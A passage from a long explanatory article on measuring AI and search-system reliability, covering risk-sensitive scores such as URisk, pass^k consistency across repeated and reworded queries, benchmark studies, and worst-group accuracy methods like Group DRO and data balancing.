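| 5 | −2.0 | −49.25 |
| 10 | −10.75 | −91.75 |

B no longer counts as an improvement once α passes about 3.9. With α at 5, either replacement has a negative score, so the company would keep whichever system it already had. Such a high α makes sense if users depend on answers that currently work, but it can also block an update that helps far more than it harms. The score also depends on how the groups are weighted. If they counted by their share of the test, URisk for B would be −1.5 even with α at zero.

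The TREC 2013 Web Track used URisk to compare entries with a standard baseline. TREC's *Web Track results* include an entry from TU Delft without special processing to avoid losses. On a common measure of ranking quality, it scored 0.225, which was 0.057 above the baseline. Its URisk score was 0.010 with α at 1 and −0.175 with α at 5. From these figures, the entry's gains averaged about 0.103 per topic and its losses about 0.046, so it broke even at an α of about 1.2. Its URisk scores were positive at an α of 1 and negative at 5 on all six measures TREC reported for it.

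A negative URisk may be due to the particular topics in the test. *Hypothesis Testing for the Risk-Sensitive Evaluation of Retrieval Systems* (Dinçer, Macdonald and Ounis, 2014) therefore divides URisk by its standard error, an estimate of how much URisk would vary between sets of topics, and calls the result TRisk. When α is zero, TRisk is the paired t-test statistic, which is commonly used to test whether two averages differ. For larger α, the paper checks the standard error by recalculating URisk with each topic left out in turn, and the two estimates agreed for all 48 entries examined.

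For B against A, TRisk is about 0.9 when α is 0 and −0.2 when α is 5. With 50 topics, a value would usually need to be above about 2 or below about −2 to rule out chance, and with four topics it would need to be even further from zero. The four groups here were also chosen rather than randomly sampled, so the calculation only illustrates the method.

### The choice of baseline

URisk depends heavily on the system chosen as the baseline. Dinçer, Ounis and Macdonald tested this with eight leading entries from TREC 2012 in *Tackling Biased Baselines in the Risk-Sensitive Evaluation of Retrieval Systems*. With α at 10 and a baseline built on the search program Indri, the entry srchvrs12c09 came first and uogTrA44xi fourth. With the entry irra12c as the baseline, the two swapped places. Both uogTrA44xi and irra12c were built on another search program, Terrier.

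A system that resembles the baseline tends to do well and badly on the same topics as the baseline, so it has few large losses against it. A system whose results are equally good overall, but which does well on different topics, has more losses, and URisk penalises it for being different. This is a problem on a leaderboard, where nobody is replacing the baseline, but not when a company compares an update with its current system, because users will lose whatever the update makes worse.

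For leaderboards, Dinçer and colleagues suggest using either the mean score of all the systems on each topic or the highest score on each topic as the baseline. Using the highest score removes the bias towards systems that resemble one baseline. However, no system can beat it on any topic, so every difference is a loss or zero, and URisk becomes −(1 + α) times the average shortfall. The penalty then has no effect on the ranking, which matches the ranking by average score whatever the value of α. Using the mean score keeps both gains and losses, although entering several similar systems would pull the mean towards their results.

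## Consistency across repeated runs and reworded questions

The measures so far describe how often a system is right on each kind of query, but not whether it would be right again if somebody repeated a query or reworded it. System B's 90% accuracy on two-step queries could mean that it always fails on the same tenth of them, or that it fails on each one a tenth of the time.

Researchers test consistency with *question families*, sets of close variants of one question that need the same reasoning, such as "Who directed *Jaws*?" and "Name the director of *Jaws*." The simplest family is an identical question asked several times. A family is like a very small group, and the strictest scoring method counts a success only if the system answers every member correctly.

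### Success at least once and success every time

*Pass@k* is the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in k tries. *Pass^k* is the share that it solves in all k tries. With a single try, both equal average accuracy. As k grows, pass@k never falls and pass^k never rises.

If a system solves a particular task with probability p, and its tries are independent, then

chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

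chance of k successes in k tries = p^k

Pass@k and pass^k average these chances over all tasks. For B's 250 two-step queries, the two possible patterns of error give the same average accuracy but very different results over four tries.

| Score | The same 25 queries always fail | Every query fails one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| pass@4 | 90% | 99.99% |
| pass^4 | 90% | 65.6% |

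Two systems that both average 90% can score anywhere from 65.6% (0.9^4) to 90% on pass^4. The score is lowest when every task has the same success rate, and highest when the system always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the rest.

The score can be even lower with reworded questions, for the same reason that adversarial accuracy can be. If B always fails on the same 10% of wordings, and each of those wordings belongs to a different family of four, B gets every wording right in only 60% of the families.

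Group accuracies don't determine which of two systems is more consistent. On queries with irrelevant information, A's accuracy of 50% is compatible with a pass^4 from 6.3% to 50%, and B's accuracy of 78% with one from 37.0% to 78%. If A fails on the same queries in every run while B's errors fall on different queries from run to run, A can have the higher pass^4 on this group even though B is much more accurate.

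Which pattern is worse depends on what a company can do about it. Once it knows which queries always fail, it can send them to a person. It can't do this with scattered errors, but it can ask the system several times. If B's errors were scattered and independent, taking the majority of three answers would raise its accuracy from 90% to 97.2%. In practice, voting doesn't always make a system steadier. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) compared ten reasoning strategies on GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. The quality of results varied most from run to run for the strategy that votes over several chains of reasoning.

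Pass@k is more useful when something can check the answers, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests, because one success is enough. Pass^k matters more when nobody checks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make this point about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases. An agent that completes 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable if it works unattended.

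Researchers often run more than k tries and calculate the score from all of them. If c of n tries succeed, the chance that k different tries drawn at random from the n are all successes is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With five successes in six tries, pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Raising the success rate to the fourth power would give 48%, but this method gives too high an estimate on average because it allows the same try to be drawn more than once.

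Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, can be estimated as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where n is the number of tries sampled and c is the number that succeeded. The Chinese-language tutorial *關於自洽性與不確定性* (tingerwu, 2026) takes this formula from OpenAI's paper on the coding model Codex and applies it to two successes in eight tries. Pass@4 is then 78.6%, whereas the shortcut 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives 68.4%.

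### Families of easy questions

In November 2026, Google DeepMind tested repeats and variants together in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which has 544 questions that most people find easy. One requires naming the colour of the third letter of each word on a pictured neon sign. The questions form 136 families of four and cover 20 basic abilities, such as counting, simple arithmetic and following instructions. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 79 of the families include images and 57 are text only, and that Google is keeping 432 of the questions private to make the test harder to game.

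Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on a single try and scored 100% on family pass@4. On the main score, family pass^4, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%. The difference between the two family scores ranged from 7.6 points for the most consistent model to 80.1 points for the least consistent.

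Family pass^4 sounds like a score for four answers, but it depends on sixteen. As Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers each of the four questions correctly on each of four tries. (Google's researchers sampled six answers to every question.)

The top five models' errors are concentrated in particular families. If the errors were scattered at random, we would expect scores between 52% and 72%, which are 96% and 98% raised to the sixteenth power. All five models did better than that. Using the fourth power instead would be a mistake, because it gives 85% and 92%, close to the models' actual scores, and would suggest that their errors are random.

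OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. Its family score was 92.4%, compared with 70.1% if its errors had been independent. On average it got 0.35 of every 16 answers wrong (2.2%), but only 7.6% of families had any errors. Those families therefore averaged about 4.6 wrong answers out of 16, rather than the 1.2 expected from independent errors. This would fit one question in each family that Astra nearly always got wrong, or several that it sometimes got wrong.

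Errors were also concentrated in questions with images. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions include an image. Models therefore went wrong at least about twice as often on questions with images as on text questions. Rojas reports that 31% of wrong answers misjudged a position, direction or path in an image, and that 23% miscounted objects. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. If a service's users start sending more photographs, its system will probably become less consistent, and more reasoning may not fix this.

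### Choosing questions that a model has failed

Kelly and colleagues accepted a starting question for a family only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This makes sense because questions that every model always answers correctly can't separate one model from another. But it means that 85.8% doesn't estimate how consistent the top five are on easy questions in general, and they would presumably do better on a random sample of them.

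Some questions may have passed this filter by luck. If each of the five models had a 95% chance of answering a question correctly, there would still be a 64% chance of at least one error in their 20 answers. Newer models will tend to do better on questions that passed this way than the original models did, even if they are no more capable. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the test over six months, part of which could be due to this effect.

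The choice of earlier models might also affect the ranking. Two came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models share weaknesses with older ones from the same company, the filter would have admitted more questions that suit OpenAI's models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol had the two highest single-try scores, but they may simply be better at these tasks. Comparing results on the starting questions and their three variants would help distinguish these explanations, because the variants did not have to fool an earlier model.

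The test also doesn't show that models are less consistent than people, because the human raters answered only once and so have no family score to compare with the models'. Faisal reports that at least three of four raters answered each starting question correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8%. That average is lower than the single-try average of the top five models, and it is probably a little too high, because the researchers dropped questions that too many raters missed.

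### How far failures concentrate in particular tasks

Longer tasks leave more room for inconsistency than a single question does. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 everyday tasks, such as finding a restaurant that everyone in a party can reach, afford and eat at. Each task came with a folder of emails, calendars and other files, some of them out of date. The models ran in five harnesses (the software that lets a model read files and take actions) and at three levels of reasoning effort. Each combination attempted every task three times.

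OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded on 62.5% of single attempts. With three attempts per task, it succeeded at least once on 75.1% of tasks and all three times on 48.8%.

Astra failed all three attempts on 24.9% of tasks, which leaves 26.3% with mixed results. For the average to be 62.5%, 14.8% of tasks must have had two successes and 11.5% must have had one. The last column shows the results expected if every attempt at every task had the same 62.5% chance of success.

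| Successes in three attempts | GPT-6 Astra | Errors scattered at random |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 48.8% | 24.4% |
| Two | 14.8% | 43.9% |
| One | 11.5% | 26.4% |
| None | 24.9% | 5.3% |

Two-thirds of Astra's failed attempts (24.9 of 37.5 percentage points) were on tasks that it failed all three times. If failures had been spread randomly across attempts, the proportion would have been 14%. Most of Astra's failures are therefore repeatable, and trying again would not correct them. But about a quarter of tasks had mixed results, so luck still made a large difference. Across all models and harnesses, the average score was 44.4%, with 61.2% of tasks solved at least once and 28.2% solved all three times, so a third of tasks had mixed results.

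(Strictly, each "task" here is one task in one harness at one level of effort. Some of the repeated failures may come from a harness that suits Astra badly and not from the task.)

A system that fails a task repeatedly may still be able to do the work. ShellBench gives no partial credit. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts by all the models chose the right place, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed because the answer did not name the files it relied on, which the user had asked for. A clearer instruction might fix many of these failures, whereas a model that kept choosing a closed restaurant would have a more serious problem.

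Some of the inconsistency comes from the grading. A language model graded 90 of the 100 tasks. When Koc and colleagues had an automated judge grade 40 unchanged pieces of work several times, six received both a pass and a fail. Random grading errors make some steady results look mixed, so Astra's scores may understate how consistent its work was.

### Answers that change while the average stays the same

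Suppose a developer updates system B and tests it again on the 250 two-step queries. It gets 225 right both times, so its accuracy is still 90%. But the update may have corrected 15 answers and made 15 others wrong, so that 30 of the 250 results changed. You can't see this from average accuracy, which changes only if those two numbers differ.

The same thing happens without any update. If B's errors fell on random queries in each run, two runs under the same conditions would disagree on about 18% of the queries (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), while each run's average stayed close to 90%. If B missed the same queries every time, the runs would never disagree.

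ShellBench shows that this is common. Astra had mixed results across its three attempts on 26.3% of tasks, so two of those attempts chosen at random had different outcomes 17.5% of the time. Yet when Koc and colleagues compared the average scores of the three attempts for each pairing of model and harness, the standard deviation was typically only 2 points. Somebody who looked only at the averages would think that the systems got the same result on a task each time.

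The simplest remedy is to publish both the number of answers that went from right to wrong and the number that went from wrong to right. URisk separates gains and losses in the same way for search topics. Running the old version twice also helps, because it shows how often answers change without an update. If two runs of the old version disagree on 18% of queries, and the old and new versions disagree on 20%, the update itself has changed very little.

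### Changes of wording

Researchers studied reworded questions well before models could do everyday office tasks. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) changed details such as names and numbers in school maths problems and found that models' scores varied between versions. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao and colleagues, 2024) argued for reporting a model's performance on the worst of several equivalent wordings as well as its average.

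A larger study suggests that small changes in the text can affect the order of models as well as their scores. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, made four kinds of change to questions from existing benchmarks:

- They introduced typing errors, extra spaces and other changes to words.
- They added characters such as quotation marks or blank lines around the question.
- They added material such as a persona or an emotional phrase.
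- They had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, paraphrase the question.

None of these changes should affect the correct answer. People and a language model checked the altered questions and found that 99.8% kept all the necessary information. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four models lost to the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Words | Added characters | Added material | Paraphrase |
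|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen-32b | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama3.1-8b | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing, the usual meaning of rewording, caused the smallest drop for every model except GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may handle paraphrases well, or that the paraphrases GPT-4o wrote were easier because they used more standard language. Real users' rewordings might therefore cause larger drops. All of these models are at least a year old, and GPT-5 ran with almost no reasoning, so newer models may well be steadier.

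Romanou and colleagues also ranked six downloadable models on each benchmark before and after each change. Across all four kinds of change, including paraphrasing, a single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases. A high percentage is easy to reach because six models form 15 pairs, and the ranking changes if even one pair swaps places.

The correlation between the old and new rankings is a better measure of the size of the effect, with 1 meaning that the order is the same. Without worked examples in the prompt, adding quotation marks or blank lines rearranged the models considerably, giving correlations between 0.63 and 0.67, while splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation hardly changed the order, giving correlations between 0.87 and 0.91.

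The study also has no repeated runs of the original wording, so some of the 63% may come from models whose order would have changed anyway. A design like that of *Humanity's First Exam*, with several tries at each of several variants, can separate the effect of rewording from variation between runs.

Asking a model to reason step by step gave only slight protection against changes to words. With the three most harmful changes, it reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from 2.79 points to 2.38. It did raise accuracy, but it corrected only 2.4 times as many answers as it made wrong, so here too the net gain was smaller than the number of answers that changed.

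### Dividing the variation by source

Whether errors are fixed or scattered is a matter of degree, and variance can measure it. Give each correct answer a 1 and each wrong answer a 0. If the average accuracy is p, the variance of these results is p(1 − p), or 0.09 for a system that is right 90% of the time. It has two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within questions

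Variance between questions arises because some questions are harder for the system than others, while variance within questions comes from the system sometimes getting the same question right and sometimes wrong. All the variance is between questions if the system gets the same ones wrong on every run and the rest right, and all of it is within questions if the system gets each one wrong one time in ten. Going by the three scores above, about 37% of the variance for GPT-6 Astra on ShellBench was within tasks and the other 63% was between them.

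Romanou and colleagues divide the variance in their *Brittlebench* results the same way, using different versions of a question instead of repeated tries. Differences between versions of the same question made up about half of the variance for most of the downloadable models, and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They treat these shares as upper limits on the effect of the changes, because they ran each version only once and could not remove run-to-run variation.

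The share of variance within questions describes how a model's errors are spread across questions, not how many there are. A model that fails on one version in a hundred, each time in a different question, has nearly all its variance within questions, although it is right 99% of the time.

Variance within questions can also have several causes. It made up more than half of the variance on two benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to saturation, meaning that the models now know the material about equally well, so differences in wording matter more. Guessing is another possible explanation, at least for GPQA, which contains very difficult science questions. A small model that guesses between four options will get the same question right on some versions and wrong on others, even if it is not sensitive to the wording.

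In *ReasonBENCH*, Potamitis and colleagues separate more sources of variance in the scores for individual questions, which they call items. They tested ten reasoning strategies on one model, and then 12 models with one simple prompt. They used six benchmarks, ranging from arithmetic puzzles to writing sonnets, and ran each combination 30 times.

| Source of variance | Ten strategies | Twelve models |
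|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, system, item and their combinations | 68.3% | 71.9% |
| Amount of text processed | 5.7% | 0.8% |
| Differences between whole runs | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Unexplained | 24.8% | 26.7% |

The third row measures only how much whole runs differ from one another, so its value can be small even when repeating a test changes which questions a system gets wrong. The gains and losses largely cancel, and the runs have similar averages. For the version of system B whose errors are completely scattered, differences between whole runs of 250 queries account for only 1/250 of the variance, or 0.4%, although the errors are entirely a matter of luck.

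Changes in individual answers must therefore appear elsewhere, probably mostly in the last row. After the analysis accounts for how well each system does on each item, the remaining variance comes mainly from the same system getting different results on the same item in different runs. The last row's share, about a quarter of the variance, is thus a better indication of inconsistency than the 1%.

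This inconsistency can affect comparisons. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require linking several facts, the best strategy beat a close competitor in only 77% of paired runs. A developer who ran each strategy once would have had roughly a one-in-four chance of not seeing the better one score higher. In the comparison between models, OpenAI's o4-mini beat Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88% of paired runs.

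Potatmitis and colleagues tried to remove the variation by setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose the most likely next word, but the runs still varied about as much as before. Rabanser and colleagues used the same setting where they could. They mention possible hardware and software causes of the variation, such as rounding differences that depend on how many other requests a server is handling.

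The shares also depend on which systems are compared. Koc and colleagues divided the variance in ShellBench's average scores between models and harnesses. With 11 models, the choice of model explained 95.7% of the variance and the choice of harness 0.36%. Among the five best models, these shares were 65.6% and 16.5%. The harness share was larger because these five models have more similar scores, not because the harness mattered more to any particular model. Adding a few very weak systems to a study like *ReasonBENCH* would have the opposite effect, increasing the differences between systems and making the share due to repeated runs look smaller.

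### Scoring consistency separately from accuracy

Pass^k combines accuracy and consistency, so a low score can mean that a system is often wrong or that it is erratic. Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, wanted a score for consistency alone. They ran each task five times and calculated

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs have the same outcome, whether success or failure, and 0.04 if they split three to two.

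Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench, which introduced pass^k, simulates customer service, with tasks such as changing a flight booking. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26. If a task's answer key is wrong, a system that handles the task correctly on every run is still scored as failing each time.

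Outcome consistency was low for all models, and pass@k was well above pass^k. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. An overall reliability score, which also covers robustness to changes and the accuracy of an agent's stated confidence, improved only slightly across models released over 24 months. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more.

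The formula may explain part of this lag. It gives the same score to a task the model completes 10% of the time and one it completes 90% of the time, and a lower score to anything in between. A model that improves from 10% to 50% on many tasks therefore becomes less consistent by this measure. This might also help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, but another possible reason is that smaller models fail more consistently.

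Five runs also make an erratic system look steadier than it is. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score zero, but over five runs it would score 0.2 on average, because five outcomes can't split evenly and sometimes four or all five agree by chance.

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to wording by having GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task, then dividing accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the originals, with a maximum score of 1. Models' scores varied widely, even though most models handled technical faults well, such as a tool that stops responding. But the ratio compares two averages, so changes in individual answers can cancel out. If paraphrasing turned 15 of B's correct answers into errors and 15 of its errors into correct answers, B would still get a perfect score.

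## Whether a higher average brings a higher worst-group score

In the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, models' accuracy rose much faster than their reliability. Most developers work on average accuracy, so it matters whether the worst-group score rises with it. Two common claims each hold under some conditions. One is that better systems get better at everything, and the other is that raising the worst-group score lowers the average.

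A system's average can rise with or without a rise in its worst-group score. If system A's accuracy on queries with irrelevant information rose from 50% to 78% and nothing else changed, its average would rise by 1.4 points. But A could raise its average from 92.3% to 97.5% by answering all the other queries correctly, and its worst-group score would still be 50%.

### When a trade-off is forced

A system must trade average accuracy against its worst-group score when two groups need different answers and it can't tell them apart. Suppose users ask "Which side of the road should I drive on?" without saying where they are, and 90% of them are in the United States and 10% in Britain. A system that always answers "right" has an average of 90% and a worst-group score of 0%. If it chooses between "right" and "left" at random with equal probability, both scores are 50%. Between these two policies,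 each extra point for the worst group lowers average accuracy by 0.8 points. More training can't help, because the queries are identical. If the system knows the user's country, or asks, it can score 100% on both.

A small model may also have room for the facts that most users ask about or for those that a few users need, but not for both. A larger model might hold all of them.

The *frontier* is the set of attainable pairs of average and worst-group accuracy in which neither score can be raised without lowering the other. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, describe how to reach the points between two systems by flipping a biased coin to decide which one answers each query. The table shows such mixtures of A and B, along with a program that sends each query to whichever system is better on that query's group.

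| Who answers | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| A | 92.3% | 50.0% |
| A or B, by a fair coin | 91.6% | 64.0% |
| B | 90.8% | 78.0% |
| The better system for each group | 94.3% | 78.0% |

Any compromise should do at least as well as the coin. A new system with an average of 91% and a worst-group score of 60% would be a poor compromise, because a coin that favours B gives the same average and a worst-group score of 74%.

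The last row shows that A and B are not on the frontier if a program can recognise the groups. Even if the program missed half of the queries with irrelevant information and sent those to A, the combination would average 93.6% with a worst-group score of 64%, better than A on both. A trade-off between two existing systems therefore doesn't prove that every system must make the same one.

### When the two scores rise together

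The best-known evidence that better systems improve everywhere is *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and tested each on data like its training data and on data that differed from it. Models that did better on the familiar data nearly always did better on the different data too.

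The relation was close to a straight line once both accuracies were on a probit scale, which converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The conversion is useful because accuracy can't exceed 100%, so progress in percentage points must slow near the top. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the new scores that the line explains.

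| Familiar data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | A new set collected in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | Photographs from a different source | 949 | 0.991 |
| Satellite images, 2002–13 | Worst region, 2016–18 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Animals photographed by automatic cameras | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |

The satellite test bears most directly on worst-group accuracy because it scores each model on the region where it does worst. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it only along the line.

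Two scores can rise together along a line and still differ. If a model's score on new data is always one standard deviation lower than its score on familiar data, a model that gets 84% on familiar data gets 50% on new data, and one that gets 97.7% gets 84%. The gap shrinks from 34 points to 14.

Some results were also clear exceptions. When models were tested on detecting tumours in tissue from a new hospital, those that scored 95% on familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The variation remained after Miller and colleagues averaged each model's score over ten training runs. For the animal photographs, models that had first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from those that had not, and R² was only 0.536 for the models without ImageNet training.

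A high R² is also easier to get when the models range from very weak to very strong. It shows that large gains in the average usually come with gains in the worst-group score, but it is less useful for choosing between two systems whose averages are a point or two apart, as a company comparing leading models usually must.

Models that are more accurate on familiar data can even do worse on new data than less accurate ones. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can be enough to cause this. A model can memorise a wrong label by relying on an irrelevant feature, which may do little harm until that feature changes.

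### When one group gains and another loses

Liang and colleagues measured accuracy separately for each group. They trained 500 models on each of six image datasets, in which a majority group typically supplied 90% of the training examples and a minority group supplied the rest, and tested them on equal numbers from both. Minority accuracy plotted against majority accuracy formed a curve, which they call a "moon shape", and the same curve appeared for different kinds of model and lengths of training.

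Three of the datasets contained a spurious correlation, such as cats appearing mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. The curve was much more pronounced in these than in the three where the minority was only rare. In some ranges, models with higher majority accuracy had consistently lower minority accuracy. This is probably because a model can improve on the majority either by recognising animals better, which helps both groups, or by relying more on the background, which harms the minority.

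Suppose that majority accuracy rises from 90% to 95% and minority accuracy falls from 60% to 40%. The average on the training mix rises from 87% to 89.5%, but the average on an even mix falls from 75% to 67.5%. Someone who saw only the training-mix averages would choose the model that does worse after the shift to an even mix.

Spurious correlations also make it hard to forecast how far accuracy will fall. Some methods estimate accuracy on new, unlabelled data from how often two models agree, and Liang and colleagues found that these estimates were systematically too high under a spurious correlation. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of such forecasting methods, reports that they failed on shifts between groups with strong spurious correlations. On groups without strong spurious correlations, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of models averaged between 0.64 and 0.79.

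Training a model to ignore a shortcut raises its worst-group score but lowers its average. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compares ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which favours rules that work equally well in several training environments. The models classified texts, and their training data contained a misleading cue about an actor.

| Test texts | Ordinary training | IRM |
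|---|---|---|
| Without the cue | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Cue agrees with the correct label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Cue contradicts the correct label | 57.4% | 67.1% |

IRM raised the lowest score by almost 10 points but lowered the average of the three scores by 3 points. On texts with the cue, it does better only if the cue is wrong more than about 60% of the time. It also lost 4.3 points on texts without the cue, where the shortcut could not have helped, so part of the drop in the average was a real loss of skill.

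*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found a similar trade-off in two models that answer questions about images, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. As the share of training examples with spurious correlations increased, accuracy rose on such questions and fell on ordinary ones. Because the training set stayed the same size, each added example replaced an ordinary one. Some of the loss may come from training on fewer ordinary questions, which a larger training set could avoid.

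### Group DRO

In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues published a training method that aims directly at the worst group, *group distributionally robust optimisation* (Group DRO). It works as follows:

1. Give every group the same weight.
2. Measure the model's loss on examples from the groups.
3. Multiply each group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η sets how fast the weights change, and rescale the weights so that they add up to one.
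4. Update the model, counting each group's examples in proportion to its weight.
5. Repeat from the second step.

If system A's error rates are used as its losses and η is 1, the four weights start at 25% each. After one round, the weight of one-step queries falls to 20.5% and that of queries with irrelevant information rises to 33.2%. If A made no progress, the weakest group's weight would reach 93% after ten rounds. In practice, the model improves on that group and the weight shifts to other groups. An earlier method put all the weight on the worst group at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found could be unstable.

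Group DRO initially failed in large neural networks because they can fit their training data perfectly. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so no group stands out as needing more weight. Sagawa and colleagues solved this with strong regularisation, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. They either penalised large values in the network far more heavily than usual or stopped training early. The table shows the effect of the penalty on classifying hair colour in celebrity photographs.

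| Training | Worst group, training data | Worst group, test | Average, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, usual penalty | 99.9% | 41.1% | 94.8% |
| Group DRO, usual penalty | 100.0% | 41.1% | 94.7% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 40.4% | 37.8% | 95.8% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 93.4% | 86.7% | 93.5% |

With the usual penalty, models trained with either method memorised the blond men in the training set without learning to recognise other blond men. The strong penalty limited the model's capacity, so it had to make some errors in training. Ordinary training concentrated these errors in the small group of blond men, where they hardly affected the average, while Group DRO did not.

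Sagawa and colleagues then searched more widely for good settings and compared three methods. "Balanced sampling" means drawing training examples from every group equally often. MultiNLI is a language test in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each cell shows average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Balanced sampling | Group DRO |
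|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| Hair colour | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

On the birds, switching from ordinary training to balanced sampling lowers average accuracy by 1.9 points and raises the worst-group score by 24.3. Switching from balanced sampling to Group DRO lowers average accuracy by another 1.6 points but raises the worst-group score by only 3.4, so the second switch gains much less for each point of average accuracy lost. On MultiNLI, balanced sampling is worse than Group DRO on both scores, so there is no trade-off between the two methods.

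Ordinary training's 3.5-point lead over Group DRO in average accuracy also applies only to the original mix of groups. It would disappear if photographs from the weakest group replaced a random 11% of the bird photographs.

Too much emphasis on small groups can lower the scores of other groups. Small groups tend to do worse in testing than in training, so Sagawa and colleagues added an allowance that made the method treat these groups' losses as larger. A moderate allowance raised the worst-group score on the birds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered the average from 96.6% to 93.7%. A larger one raised the score for waterbirds on land but lowered it for landbirds on land.

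Whether Group DRO harms the larger groups also depends on the data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) applied it to classifiers that had already finished ordinary training. On one version of an artificial dataset of squares, Group DRO corrected about half of the minority examples but made the model less accurate on the majority. On another version, it corrected many minority examples while majority accuracy stayed high.

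### Balancing the data

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) tested a much simpler method that came close to Group DRO. The method discards training examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest. In the bird dataset, this leaves 56 images per group, or 224 of the original 4,795. Its worst-group score averaged 78.8% over four datasets, compared with 80.5% for Group DRO and 73.5% for ordinary training, and each pass through the data took 5 minutes instead of 39.

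Group DRO's lead came entirely from MultiNLI, where it scored 78.0% and training on the reduced dataset scored 68.9%. On the other three datasets, discarding examples did slightly better on average (82.2% against 81.3%). Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the spurious correlation in MultiNLI, between contradictions and words such as "never", affects only a small part of the data. If so, removing it completely improves the score only a little, which doesn't make up for the large loss from discarding most of the examples.

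Discarding data also made regularisation much less important. Without strong regularisation, the average worst-group score fell by 10.3 points for Group DRO and by 1.5 points for models trained on the reduced datasets. Removing the surplus majority examples gives a model less opportunity to learn the shortcut.

Some of the apparent benefit of Group DRO may also have come from comparing it with poorly tuned ordinary training. When Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method, ordinary training scored 85.5% on the worst group of birds, up from 63.7% in the earlier comparison and only 1.6 points below Group DRO. They chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which is data set aside for choosing between models. When they chose by average accuracy instead, the methods' worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, so group labels seemed to matter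 more for choosing a model than for training it.

### A comparison of 20 methods

Yang and colleagues tested these conclusions on a larger scale in 2023. They trained over 10,000 models to compare 20 training methods on 12 datasets of photographs, text, medical notes and chest X-rays. In their main comparison, the methods had the correct answers, known as classes, but no information about attributes such as background or gender.

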